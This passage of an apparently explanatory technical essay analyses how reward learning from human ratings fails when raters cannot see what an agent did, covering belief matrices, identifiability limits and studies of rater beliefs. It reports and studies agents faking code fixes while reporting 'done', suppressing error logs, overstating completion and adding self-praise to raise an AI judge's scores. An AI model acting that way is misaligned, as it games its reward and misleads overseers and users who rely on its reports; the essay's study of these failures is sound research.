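If the rater trusted both reports equally, the denominator would be zero and the second report would add nothing. If the rater trusted them almost equally, the calculation would work in principle but would magnify errors. With beliefs of 90% and 85%, the two reports would look worth 7 and 5.5, and the learner would divide 1.5 by 0.05. An error of 0.5 in one of the apparent values would shift the answer by 10, compared with 1.25 in the original case. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) face a similar difficulty in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, where the learner cannot see the state. They add a stabilising term that biases the estimate when the data vary too little.

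The calculation assumes that a genuine fix is worth 10 whichever report follows it, and that the value of a faked fix doesn't depend on the report either. But a rater might resent a fake more when the agent confidently calls it "done". There would then be four unknown values, one for each combination of fix and report, and still only two equations. The naive answer, which gives 7 to every run reported as "done" and −5 to every run reported as "should be fixed", would fit again. Assuming that the wording has no value of its own rules out this answer, because the answer gives identical fixes values that differ by 12 depending on the report.

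Differences between raters can provide the same information as differences between reports. If one rater gives "done" a 90% chance of being genuine and another gives it 50%, their ratings of that one report supply the same two equations, provided that both raters value the fixes equally. This is a case of a general result by Skalse and colleagues, which is that combining two sources of feedback leaves strictly less ambiguity than using either alone if each resolves something the other leaves open.

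### How many facts the ratings can contain

An observation adds information only if the learner could not have predicted its rating from the ratings of other observations. Suppose the agent writes "may have changed something", and the rater thinks there is a 45% chance that the agent made a genuine fix, a 5% chance that it faked one and a 50% chance that it changed nothing.

| Observation | Genuine fix | Faked fix | No change |
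|---|---|---|---|
| "done" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "no change" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "may have changed something" | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The third row is the average of the first two, so its apparent value must be the average of theirs, 3.5, whatever the true returns are. The third value therefore gives the learner no new information.

Rows are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others (weights may be negative). Let r be the largest number of linearly independent rows in B. The apparent values of r such rows determine the rest. Comparisons reveal only differences between apparent values, so the ratings contain at most r − 1 independent facts about the returns. With n trajectories, there are n − 1 differences to find. If the returns could be anything, n − r of them would stay undetermined, even with unlimited data.

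Knowing that the returns come from a reward function can reduce the number of unknowns. If it takes d independent numbers, including the overall constant, to specify a return function, then at least d − r dimensions of ambiguity remain. Recovering the true returns up to a constant therefore requires at least d linearly independent rows of belief. That many rows are not always enough, because some may become redundant once the learner accounts for how rewards add up.

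A bare pass/fail report has only two possible results, so even unlimited ratings show only how much better a pass looks than a fail. The agent might have passed by solving the problem, by deleting the test or by writing code that recognises the test's input. The learner finds out only the average value of these possibilities, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is.

Free text allows any number of different reports, so the limit becomes whether they change the rater's beliefs in different ways. A thousand messages that all leave the odds between a genuine and a faked fix at 9 to 1 add no information beyond the first two rows of the table, while a single message that shifts those odds is enough to supply the missing information. But a real agent's run can end in vastly more than three ways, and the rater's beliefs would need to vary in as many ways unless the value of a run depends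 on only a few of its features.

### Two installation tasks

The counting bound alone shows that the CUDA example must be ambiguous. Its eight possible runs produce only five different logs, but their returns depend on six independent numbers: a baseline and the values of the drivers, an open success, a hidden success, an open failure and a hidden failure.

Success with suppression and success without it produce the same log. If the rater thinks the two are equally likely, and both are truly worth 11, the rater will value the log at 11. A rater who valued success with suppression at 11 + x and success without it at 11 − x would also value the log at 11. Each kind of success occurs in only one of the runs, so the rest of the data do not restrict x.

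Even a small x can change the best policy. In the earlier example, the true averages are 3.5 for installing openly and 3 for suppressing errors. With x, they become 3.5 − 0.5x and 3 + 0.5x, so suppressing errors has the higher average once x exceeds 0.5, even with the correct belief matrix.

Silent logs also leave the reward undetermined, because an empty log, like one that mentions only the drivers, can follow either stopping or a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues assume that the rater is equally suspicious of both logs. If that suspicion is 0.5, lowering the value of stopping by 3 and raising the value of a hidden failure by 3 changes no apparent value. With these changes, stopping and a hidden failure are both worth −2 after a driver installation, which is the naive answer.

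This second gap would close if the rater were less suspicious of the empty log. Suppose the suspicion is 0.5 when the log mentions the drivers and 0.2 when it is empty, and x now stands for how much worse a hidden failure is than stopping. We know from the visible failures that the drivers are worth 1. The two silent logs look worth −2 and −1.2, a difference of 0.8, so 1 − 0.5x = −0.2x − 0.8, which gives x = 6. The calculation works because a hidden failure is equally bad with or without the drivers.

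Additive rewards resolve all of the ambiguity in Lang and colleagues' other installation task. An agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. By default the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as stopping after Python. The agent can also turn on verbose logging, which shows the success but produces long output that the user dislikes. The best policy is to install NumPy with the default logging. A naive learner instead makes the agent stop after Python if the rater readily assumes that NumPy was installed, or log verbosely if the rater doubts it.

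Let Python be worth 1, a quiet NumPy installation a further 5, and a failed attempt −1. An attempt to install NumPy before Python always fails. The rater sees three relevant runs clearly:

| What happened | Return |
|---|---|
| Agent did nothing | 0 |
| NumPy failed, without Python | −1 |
| Python installed, then NumPy failed | 0 |

The last two rows differ only in Python, so Python is worth 1, and stopping after Python must be worth 0 + 1 = 1. The learner can work this out even though the rater never sees that run clearly. Now suppose that when a log mentions only Python, the rater believes there is a 10% chance that NumPy was installed too. The rater then values the log at 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. Subtracting the known part, 0.9, leaves 0.6, and dividing by 0.1 gives 6, the correct value for the quiet installation; the same calculation works for any probability above zero.

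The belief matrix has a nonzero kernel here because two runs share a log. But the only changes in the kernel raise the return of one of these runs, lower the return of the other, and leave the rest unchanged, and no reward function can produce such a change. Lang and Forré give the general rule, which describes each run by how often each step occurs in it and each observation by how often the rater expects each step to have occurred. If no reward function is ruled out, the ratings determine the returns if and only if every run's description is a weighted sum of the observations' descriptions.

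Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware learning on simulated raters in the NumPy and CUDA tasks. For NumPy, it produced the best policy with both a trusting rater and a doubtful one, while naive learning failed with both. For CUDA, with suspicion and success probability both at 0.5, it produced a policy that suppressed errors, as naive learning had. With suspicion at 0.9 and success probability at 0.1, it produced the correct policy of stopping after the drivers, but Lang and colleagues attributed this to luck because the ratings did not determine the answer.

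Differences in duration can also help separate the rewards of states that look alike. In an example from Lang and colleagues, the rater sees a blank screen during either of two hidden states, one of which usually lasts longer. Suppose the rater gives the longer-lasting state a 20% chance when the blank lasts one step and a 50% chance when it lasts two. Each state's reward per step is the same however long the blank lasts, so the two blanks give two different equations for the two rewards. If both states tended to last equally long, the rater's beliefs would not vary with the length of the blank, and the two rewards could not be separated.

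All of these solutions require different runs to pass through the same states. Lang and colleagues prove that if the runs can be ordered so that each contains a state absent from all earlier ones, then every return function can be produced by some reward function. This matters for language models because researchers often define the state as the whole text so far. Every run then ends in a unique state, so requiring rewards to add up across states doesn't rule out any return function. If two such runs produce the same report and observations are deterministic, some ambiguity always remains, and the naive answer is always feedback-compatible. Ruling out the naive answer requires a further assumption about what the rater values, such as the earlier one that the wording of a report has no value of its own.

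### When observations are noisy or unknown

A report that is sometimes wrong can be more useful than one that always hides a distinction. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with two outcomes, one worth −1 and the other worth 2. The rater sees a signal that indicates the correct outcome two-thirds of the time. If the rater initially considers the outcomes equally likely, they will believe either signal with probability ⅔. They therefore expect a value of ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 2 = 0 after the signal for the worse outcome, and 1 after the signal for the better one.

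A learner with access to the signals the rater saw can divide the difference in apparent value, 1, by the difference in belief, ⅓. This gives 3, the true difference between the outcomes. The calculation is possible because the noise makes the rater's belief vary.

The learner may know what happened in each run without knowing which signal the rater received. It then sees an average over the possible signals. With β = 1, a rater with one signal of each kind picks the worse-looking run 26.9% of the time. When the learner compares a truly worse run with a truly better one, there are three cases:

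- Both signals are correct, with probability 4/9, and the rater picks the worse run 26.9% of the time.
- Both are wrong, with probability 1/9, and the rater picks the worse run 73.1% of the time.
- The two signals are the same, with probability 4/9, and the rater chooses at random.

Overall, the rater picks the worse run 42.3% of the time. A naive learner would infer a difference in value of only 0.31. A learner that knows how often the signal is wrong can work backwards from 42.3% to 26.9%, which corresponds to a difference of 1 in apparent value. From that, it can calculate the true difference of 3.

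In general, the learner must undo two averages, one over what the rater might have seen and one over what the rater might have believed. Lang and colleagues put the probability of each observation given each trajectory in a matrix O, with one row per trajectory. If there are as many observations as trajectories and no row of O is a weighted sum of the others, the learner can undo the first average. It can also undo the second if the rater updates correctly on the evidence and initially gives every trajectory a nonzero probability. The ratings then determine the true returns up to a constant, even though the learner never finds out what the rater saw.

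With deterministic observations, the first step is trivial because the learner can work out the observation from the trajectory. The second step is harder because B has fewer rows than columns whenever two trajectories share an observation. Its kernel then contains nonzero vectors, so the learner has to rely on restrictions on the possible returns.

Noise does not always help, even if each trajectory produces observations at its own distinctive rates. Lang and colleagues give this counterexample:

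| Trajectory | Chance of observation 1 | Chance of observation 2 | Chance of observation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

The rater sees a single observation of the trajectory, and the row for C is the average of the rows for A and B. If the rater thinks the three trajectories equally likely beforehand, raising the values of A and B by 1 each and lowering the value of C by 2 leaves every observation looking as good as before, so no number of ratings would reveal the change. A rater who could draw many observations from the same trajectory would eventually know which one it was.

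## Why the rater's beliefs cannot be read off the ratings

Belief-aware learning needs the belief matrix B, but a real developer starts with only the ratings. These depend on both the rater's beliefs and the reward, and the learner cannot separate the two from ratings alone. A rater may give "done" a low rating because they doubt that the fix is genuine, or because they don't care much for genuine fixes.

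### Two raters with the same ratings

Earlier, the learner recovered one rater's values from the reports "done" and "should be fixed". A second rater might want faked fixes, perhaps to collect examples of them for research, and think that "done" usually means a fake.

| | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a genuine fix | 10 | −20 |
| Value of a faked fix | −20 | 10 |
| Belief that "done" means genuine | 0.9 | 0.1 |
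| Belief that "should be fixed" means genuine | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Apparent value of "done" | 7 | 7 |
| Apparent value of "should be fixed" | −5 | −5 |

If "no change" is worth 0 to both raters, their choice probabilities are the same for every pair of messages, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Yet an agent should repair the code if it serves the first rater and fake every repair if it serves the second.

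Many other combinations fit too. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rater's beliefs that "done" and "should be fixed" mean a genuine fix. Subtracting one apparent value from the other gives

(p₁ − p₂) · (G(genuine) − G(faked)) = 12

The ratings determine this product but neither of its factors. Values of 100 and −100 with beliefs of 53.5% and 47.5% produce the same ratings as values of 7 and −5 with beliefs of 100% and 0%. Each rating is an average of the two values, so it must lie between them. One kind of fix must therefore be worth at least 7 and the other at most −5, but the ratings don't show which is which.

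Adding more kinds of report would not help, and neither would adding a second rater with the same values but different beliefs, because each addition brings a new unknown belief along with a new equation. Variety helped earlier only because the learner knew how the beliefs varied.

Economists face a version of this problem because they traditionally infer beliefs from bets. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) uses the example of a woman with an ill husband who would give up three dollars payable if he dies for one dollar payable if he recovers. She may think recovery is 75% likely and value money equally in both cases. Or she may think it is 50% likely and expect money to be worth three times as much to her if he lives. As *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) explains, any belief that gives every outcome some probability fits the same choices if the utilities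 are rescaled to match. The traditional solution is to assume that the payoff is worth the same whatever happens. For our rater, that would mean assuming that a genuine fix and a faked one are equally good, which is the naive learner's mistake.

### Behaviour and values in general

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's reasoning, biases and false beliefs. The observer knows the environment and what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. From this behaviour, the observer has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

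Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. An agent that tries to serve the person therefore has no safe policy. Whatever policy it follows, its loss under some compatible reward function is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward function.

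Such results usually go away if the learner prefers simpler explanations, and the main contribution of the work is to argue that this one does not. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They then point to three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour:

- The person wants nothing, and acts as they do out of fixed habit.
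- The person wants only to do whatever they in fact do, and succeeds every time.
- The person wants to avoid whatever they in fact do, and fails every time.

Any explanation contains a program for the behaviour, since running its planner on its reward function produces that behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour, and each absurd explanation is only a few lines longer than that program. A realistic explanation must record much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue, but do not prove, that the realistic explanation is longer than the absurd ones.

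Simplicity also doesn't help us tell a reward function from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and add an instruction for the planner to reverse it back, the behaviour stays the same and the description is only a few symbols longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a weakness in the argument. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the single character 0. Their claims hold for languages that express basic operations briefly, but there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

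In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) raise a different objection, that the theorem gives the planner too much freedom. They argue that the impossibility depends on being able to choose how the person computes a decision. If that computation is fixed, not every reward function can be made to fit. The Boltzmann-rational model fixes it and excludes all three absurd explanations. But Gong and Zhang concede that the solution is still not unique, and the two raters in the table show how bad this can be. Both are Boltzmann-rational and hold proper probabilities, and neither is simpler than the other, because exchanging the labels "genuine" and "faked" turns one into the other.

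### Adding an assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the person's values or reasoning that it cannot learn from behaviour. People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

In the coding example, the learner can rule out the second rater by assuming only that the rater trusts "done" more than "should be fixed". Then p₁ − p₂ is positive, so a genuine fix must be worth more than a faked one. Combined with the limits above, this puts a genuine fix at 7 or more, no change at 0, and a faked fix at −5 or less, so the learner can rank the three outcomes correctly without knowing any of the probabilities.

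But a ranking is still not enough when a method's outcome is uncertain. Suppose a repair method produces a genuine fix 60% of the time and otherwise hides the bug by accident. Its expected value is 2.2 if a fix is worth 7 and a hidden bug −5, but −2 if they are worth 10 and −20, even though both cases rank the fix above the hidden bug. The assumption behind the ranking may also be false. A rater who has seen confident agents cheat might trust the more hesitant report, and the learner would then get the ranking backwards.

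Both raters fit the default assumption that people are noisily rational equally well, so starting the learner from that assumption does not help here, although Armstrong and Mindermann call the approach promising.

The alternative is evidence about the person beyond the choices in question. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player, Alice, holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think she will win because the odds favor her, or she may want Bob to win and think he will because he is so confident. Both her values and her beliefs differ between the two cases, but they lead to the same action. We could tell which case is true by inspecting her reasoning, if we knew what each part of it stood for, or by watching what she does when she knows Bob's hand. Similarly,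 we could show a rater some runs in full, so that we can learn their values from ratings that don't depend on guesses about what happened.

### What a model of beliefs must contain

Lang and colleagues work out what B would look like for an ideally rational rater. This rater needs three things:

- a prior over policies, which says how likely the agent is to behave in each possible way
- knowledge of the environment, including how runs start and what each action leads to
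- knowledge of what is visible, meaning the probability of each observation in each state

The rater begins with the prior and updates by Bayes' rule after each observation:

new belief ∝ P(observation | new state) × P(new state | old state, policy) × old belief

The sign ∝ means that the rater rescales the results to sum to 1. The belief covers the policy as well as the states, so the rater jointly infers what happened and what sort of agent did it. To get a row of B, the rater sums each trajectory's final probabilities over all policies.

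The rater who gives "done" a 90% chance of being true may think that a repair attempt succeeds 75% of the time and that there is a one-in-three chance this agent is careless. After a failure, a careful agent reports "no change", while a careless one fakes the fix and reports "done". A genuine "done" then has probability 75% and a faked one has probability ⅓ × 25%, or about 8.3%, so the odds that a "done" is genuine are 9 to 1, or 90%.

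If the same agent attempts two repairs, the rater's trust in the second report depends on the first. A "no change" proves that the agent is careful, so the rater fully believes the next "done". After one "done", the chance that the agent is careless rises to 40%, and the rater is only 88% sure that a second "done" is genuine. A model that assigned one fixed level of trust to each message could not represent this dependence on earlier reports.

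Different assumptions can lead to the same belief. A rater who thinks that half of attempts succeed and that one agent in nine is careless also gives "done" a 90% chance of being genuine. A rational rater could also want fakes, because someone who expects one attempt in ten to succeed and every agent to fake the rest will rationally give "done" a 10% chance of being genuine.

The ideal rater knows the true environment and exactly what it makes visible, so only the rater's prior over policies is unknown. Real raters can be wrong about all three. In the CUDA example, a rater who doesn't know that an agent can discard error messages has no reason to suspect a hidden failure, however little they trust the agent. Lang and colleagues note that beliefs can differ between people, and suggest that a developer could train a model to predict them instead of specifying them by hand. The training data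 would have to include more than ratings.

### Finding out what raters believe

A developer could ask the raters what they believe. If their answers are accurate, the learner can use them as B and solve for the values as before. But the probabilities people state may differ from the ones they use when rating. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that economists' solutions all rely on data beyond ordinary choices.

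Paying raters for accurate predictions could make their answers more careful, but it runs into the same problem as the sick husband example. A bet on whether a fix is genuine reveals the rater's belief only if the money is worth the same to them either way. That is plausible for a contractor with no stake in the code, but less so for a user whose product depends on it. Someone would also have to check enough runs to settle the bets.

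A developer can also fix the raters' values and infer their beliefs. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) describes a method that infers how a person thinks an environment works from how they act in it, then uses the result to correct a learner's conclusions about the person's goals. Gong and Zhang point out that the first step requires the person's reward function. For reports, a developer could run practice tasks in which raters are told to count a genuine fix as 10 and a faked one as −20. If the ratings then implied that a report of "done" was worth 7, the raters' belief that the fix was genuine would be (7 + 20) / 30, or 90%. This works if the raters follow the instructions and carry the same beliefs over to real tasks.

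The developer could instead try to change the raters. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) studied whether people can be led to express preferences that fit a chosen model more closely.

### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

Gong and Zhang tried to infer both the rater's reward and their beliefs about the robot's dynamics from ratings alone. Their method, GeReL, assumes that a person imagines the best behaviour for the robot, given what they want and how they think the robot works, and rates a run by how well it matches that behaviour. Starting from prior distributions over rewards and believed dynamics, the method searches for the combination that best explains the ratings.

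In a simulated 7 × 7 grid, the raters wrongly believed that the robot's "up" and "down" actions were reversed. GeReL learned rewards at a distance of 12.17 from the true ones. A version that assumed the raters understood the robot had a distance of 26.72 and learned roughly the opposite of the true preferences. However, the simulated raters' error was systematic and of a kind the method could represent. Gong and Zhang also say that learning beliefs as well as rewards makes the lack of a unique solution worse, though the priors they use help to choose among the solutions.

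GeReL was also tested on people's ratings of a coffee-delivery robot, with 12 usable participants for a humanoid robot and 12 for a wheeled one. Before seeing any runs, participants rated how likely the robot was to spill coffee while holding an umbrella and how much they minded it getting wet. On a five-point scale, expected spilling averaged 3.58 for the humanoid and 2.92 for the wheeled robot, although the humanoid was less likely to spill. Concern about getting wet averaged 3.67 for the humanoid and 2.83 for the wheeled robot. GeReL's estimates from the ratings put the two robots in the same order as the participants' answers on both questions, while the version that assumed correct beliefs reversed the order for concern about getting wet. The sample is small and the check covers only the direction of the differences, but it shows how a few direct questions can test a belief model.

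A cleaner separation is possible when the beliefs are about the future. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider raters who compare short clips and take into account how each would continue. The rater scores a clip by

(sum of the rewards in the clip) + V(final state)

where V is the value the rater expects to follow. A chess player may prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen only because it makes a win more likely. In this model, that preference belongs in V and the reward is for winning.

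Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a reward function and V together fit all the rater's preferences between clips, the reward function correctly expresses what the rater wants, even if V rests on false beliefs. They assume that a reward function can express the rater's preferences over complete futures, and that the rater judges each clip by the future they imagine after it. They also assume that the imagined future eventually stops depending on where it starts, so that a clip has only a temporary effect.

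The separation works because rewards depend on the steps in the clip, while V depends only on where the clip ends. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels and the choice depends only on rewards. In a simulated 5 × 5 grid, two raters had the same goal, but one wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and reappear on the opposite side. From about 15,000 comparisons from either rater, the learner recovered their shared reward function with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

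This does not apply when outcomes are hidden. Marklund and Van Roy assume that rewards depend on states the rater can see, and they leave partial observability to future work. When two coding runs both end in "done", comparing them cancels the value of what happened along with the rater's guess about it.

### Experiments on beliefs about the agent

There is good evidence that people's beliefs about an environment change the feedback they give. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, ran a randomised trial with 211 people. They taught participants how a grid world worked, then used written instructions to change that understanding. The participants' beliefs partly explained how the instructions affected their feedback, whether they were comparing runs, correcting them or deciding when to switch the agent off.

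In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied raters' beliefs about what an agent can do. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one, so the right preference depends on how well the car will drive after training. In their model, raters judge each action by assuming that the agent will act afterwards with the skill they believe it has.

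They tested the consequences with simulated raters in a 7 × 7 grid containing a goal and two cliff squares. The agent acted at random at a fixed rate, and the raters assumed either the correct rate or a wrong one. When the agent never acted at random, its average return was 7.92 if the raters knew this and 1.71 if they assumed a rate of 30%. At a true rate of 50%, the return was −7.36 if the raters assumed the correct rate and −8.45 if they assumed no random actions, because the agent then learned to walk too close to the cliffs. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four rates tested. At the fourth, 10%, the return was 3.11 if the raters assumed no random actions and 1.47 if they assumed the correct rate.

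For the human study, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people, kept 146 after attention checks, and then balanced the three groups at 46 each. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each with one faster car and one more cautious car. The analysis averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extremely high confidence.

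People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the other is. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

The study is ambiguous in the same way as the ratings in the table, because a crash video may lower people's opinion of the car but may also make them care more about safety. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn, and GPT-4's scoring of the answers suggested that the crash group thought less of the car's driving. This supports the explanation that the video changed people's beliefs, but it doesn't rule out a change in their values.

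These raters saw everything that happened in each clip. They were uncertain about what the car would do next, whereas a rater who reads "done" is uncertain about what the agent has already done. Both judgments depend on the rater's prior over policies, so someone who thinks an agent is incompetent or careless should also be less ready to believe its reports. The study therefore makes it plausible that a short video could change how raters interpret a report, but it did not measure that effect or test whether people combine their opinion of an agent with a report even roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

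The two cases also call for different beliefs. Dandekar and colleagues want raters to judge actions by what the agent will be able to do after training, and they recommend showing raters representative runs of the current agent to keep their expectations realistic. To interpret a report, a rater instead needs to know how the agent behaved when it wrote that report. If training will make a careless agent careful, the rater should expect good work from it in future but still doubt its current claim that a task is done.

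## When the agent writes the report that is rated

How far a rater should trust a report depends on the agent that wrote it, but the basic theory leaves this out. Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the environment, and not directly on the agent's actions. This assumption fits a log, which software writes according to fixed rules. The agent in the CUDA example could discard error messages, but it could not make the log show a success that never happened. An agent that writes its own report can claim such a success. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are growing, but they leave such cases out of their analysis.

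### Making the report part of the state

The earlier theorems still apply when the agent writes the report, as long as the state includes that report. In the coding example, the state would then include both what happened to the code and what the agent wrote about it. Writing "done" is an action that changes the state. The rater sees only the written part, so what the rater sees again depends only on the state.

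Letting the agent write what it likes makes the set of trajectories much larger. Until now, a run that changed nothing always ended in "no change". Now each of the three outcomes can come with any message, so ten messages give 30 trajectories but only ten observations. If we assume that wording has no value of its own, there are again only three unknown values. But each row of the belief matrix must allow for runs that the example used to exclude, such as one in which the agent changed nothing and wrote "done".

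When the agent can write any report, its score also stops depending on its work. Observation return depends only on what the rater sees, which is now whatever the agent writes. If "done" has the highest apparent value, the policy with the best average rating writes "done" every time, whatever it has done to the code. In the CUDA example, by contrast, the agent had to install CUDA to get the best log.

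The rater's task changes too. For an ideal rater, the odds that "done" means a genuine fix and not a faked one are

[P(genuine) × P("done" given genuine)] / [P(faked) × P("done" given faked)]

When software writes a log, the chance of each message after each outcome depends on the software, and a rater could look it up, but when the agent writes a report, that chance depends on the agent's policy.

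Policies differ widely in how often they admit that their work is incomplete. In the file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 admitted this in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6-luna in 3 of 78. Assuming neither model reported a gap in a complete review, 52% of Opus 5's reports without an admission came from complete reviews, compared with 23% of GPT-5.6-luna's. A rater who had learned from one model how far to trust such reports would misjudge the other's.

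The errors in agents' reports seem to be overstatements of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents that build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that raters can usually believe an admission of failure and have more reason to doubt a claim of completion.

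Some systems have learned to praise their own work. Yang and colleagues describe one case, Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that predicts the output of software tools began adding assurances of success to its predictions. Its scores from an AI judge rose, but its predictions did not become more accurate. The paper also cites a test in which a fixed, persuasive answer that ignored the task won less than 1% of comparisons, so assurances do not always persuade judges.

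### How the meaning of "done" drifts

The rater in the previous section believed that repairs succeed 75% of the time and that one agent in three is careless, meaning that it fakes the fix after a failure instead of admitting the failure. The rater therefore gave "done" a 90% chance of being genuine. Suppose both beliefs are correct, and one in three policies in the developer's starting pool is careless. The rater values "done" at 7 and "no change" at 0.

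| Agent | True average return | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 | 0.75 × 7 = 5.25 |
| Careless | 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−20) = 2.5 | 7 |

Across the whole pool, the true return and the rating both average 5.83, so the rater is neither too trusting nor too suspicious overall. But the ratings rank the careless agent highest, so training on them selects it. Only 75% of that agent's "done" reports are genuine, so the rater's belief about such reports was accurate for the pool but is wrong for this agent.

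The share of genuine fixes among "done" reports can fall much further. A careless agent scores 7 on every run whether or not it tries to repair the code, so the ratings give it no reason to try, and any pressure to finish quickly favours faking the fix without trying. Each fall of ten percentage points in the share lowers the true average by 3, and the average is negative once the share is below two-thirds. If the share falls to 20%, the true average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−20) = −14. The rating stays at 7 unless someone inspects enough runs to correct the rater's belief.

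The mistakes agents make in ordinary use also change over time. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026, to find cases where the developer objected to something the agent had done. Such problems became less common, but a growing share of them involved agents misreporting their own work. False reports may therefore have become more or less common overall, so a rater relying on old beliefs might now be too trusting or too suspicious. The study also misses every false report that the developer didn't notice and so went on believing.

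### A rater who knows the policy

Ratings are right on average, as noted earlier, if the rater knows the agent's current policy and updates perfectly. Lang and colleagues' proof also requires the rater to know how the environment works. Write P(s) for the probability that the policy produces trajectory s, and P(o|s) for the probability that the rater then sees observation o. The average rating is

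J_obs = Σ_s P(s) · Σ_o P(o|s) · Σ_s′ P(s′|o) · G(s′)

where s′ runs over the trajectories that the rater considers possible. Adding up P(s) · P(o|s) over all s gives P(o), the overall probability of the observation. By Bayes' rule, P(o) · P(s′|o) equals P(s′) · P(o|s′), and the probabilities P(o|s′) add up to 1 over all observations. This leaves

J_obs = Σ_s′ P(s′) · G(s′) = J

When 20% of the fixes are genuine, such a rater values every "done" at −14, which is the true average.

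This would require the rater to know the probability of every action in every state, and no real rater comes close. For a language model, nobody can read those probabilities off its billions of parameters. Lang and colleagues point out that a rater who did know them would not need to observe anything, because they could work out the policy's average return directly.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that somewhat less knowledge is enough for calibrated beliefs, meaning that things the person thinks 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Someone who knows the agent's first policy and how training updates it can work out each later policy. Someone with only a prior over policies will also have calibrated beliefs if the prior is calibrated. But the rater of the careful and careless agents had a calibrated prior, and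 the ratings still favoured the wrong agent.

Even a fully informed rater's ratings would be hard to use in ordinary RLHF. A reward model gives a trajectory the same score whichever policy produced it, but this rater would value "done" at 7 from one policy and at −14 from another. The developer would therefore have to collect new ratings and train a new reward model after every substantial change in the agent.

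### A belief matrix estimated once

Belief-aware learning still works when raters' beliefs are outdated, as long as the belief matrix B describes those beliefs correctly. Suppose raters still think a fix is 90% likely to be genuine when the report says "done" and 50% likely when it says "should be fixed", although most fixes are now faked. Their ratings remain 7 and −5, and a learner with the correct B still recovers values of 10 for a genuine fix and −20 for a fake one. If the learner can detect a fake fix from the trajectory, it will score that fix at −20, whatever the rater thought of it.

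The trouble starts when the raters' beliefs change and B does not. Suppose they discover the fakes and lower their trust in "done" to 20%, so that they now value it at −14. A learner that still uses the old B has to solve

0.9 · G(genuine) + 0.1 · G(faked) = −14

0.5 · G(genuine) + 0.5 · G(faked) = −5

The solution assigns a reward of −16.25 to a genuine fix and 6.25 to a faked one. The learned reward therefore favors fakes, even though the raters marked "done" down because they dislike them.

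A small change causes a much smaller error. If trust in "done" had fallen only to 85%, the learner would have inferred a difference of 26.25 between the two kinds of fix instead of 30. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that when the ratings leave no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in B causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns. In the example, the inferred difference shrinks to zero as trust in "done" falls to 50%, and it has the wrong sign below that.

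A developer who estimates B once and then trains against it is therefore assuming that the raters will learn nothing about the agent. It is safer to measure their beliefs again with each batch of ratings and use those beliefs to interpret that batch. A change in belief then becomes useful. If "done" was worth 7 to raters when they thought it 90% likely to be true and −14 when they thought it 20% likely, the difference between a genuine and a faked fix must be 21 / 0.7 = 30, and the learner can find this from one kind of report. This assumes that the raters' values stayed the same, which is hard to check if an unpleasant discovery changed their beliefs.

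Telling raters in advance what to believe is hard because the agent's future behaviour depends on their ratings. Dandekar and colleagues face the same problem with raters who judge an agent by its expected skill. They define the ideal belief as one that leads raters to give preferences that train the best policy attainable from the available comparisons. They use this belief only as a theoretical reference point, and working it out may require knowledge that nobody has.

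### When a well-meaning assistant hides information

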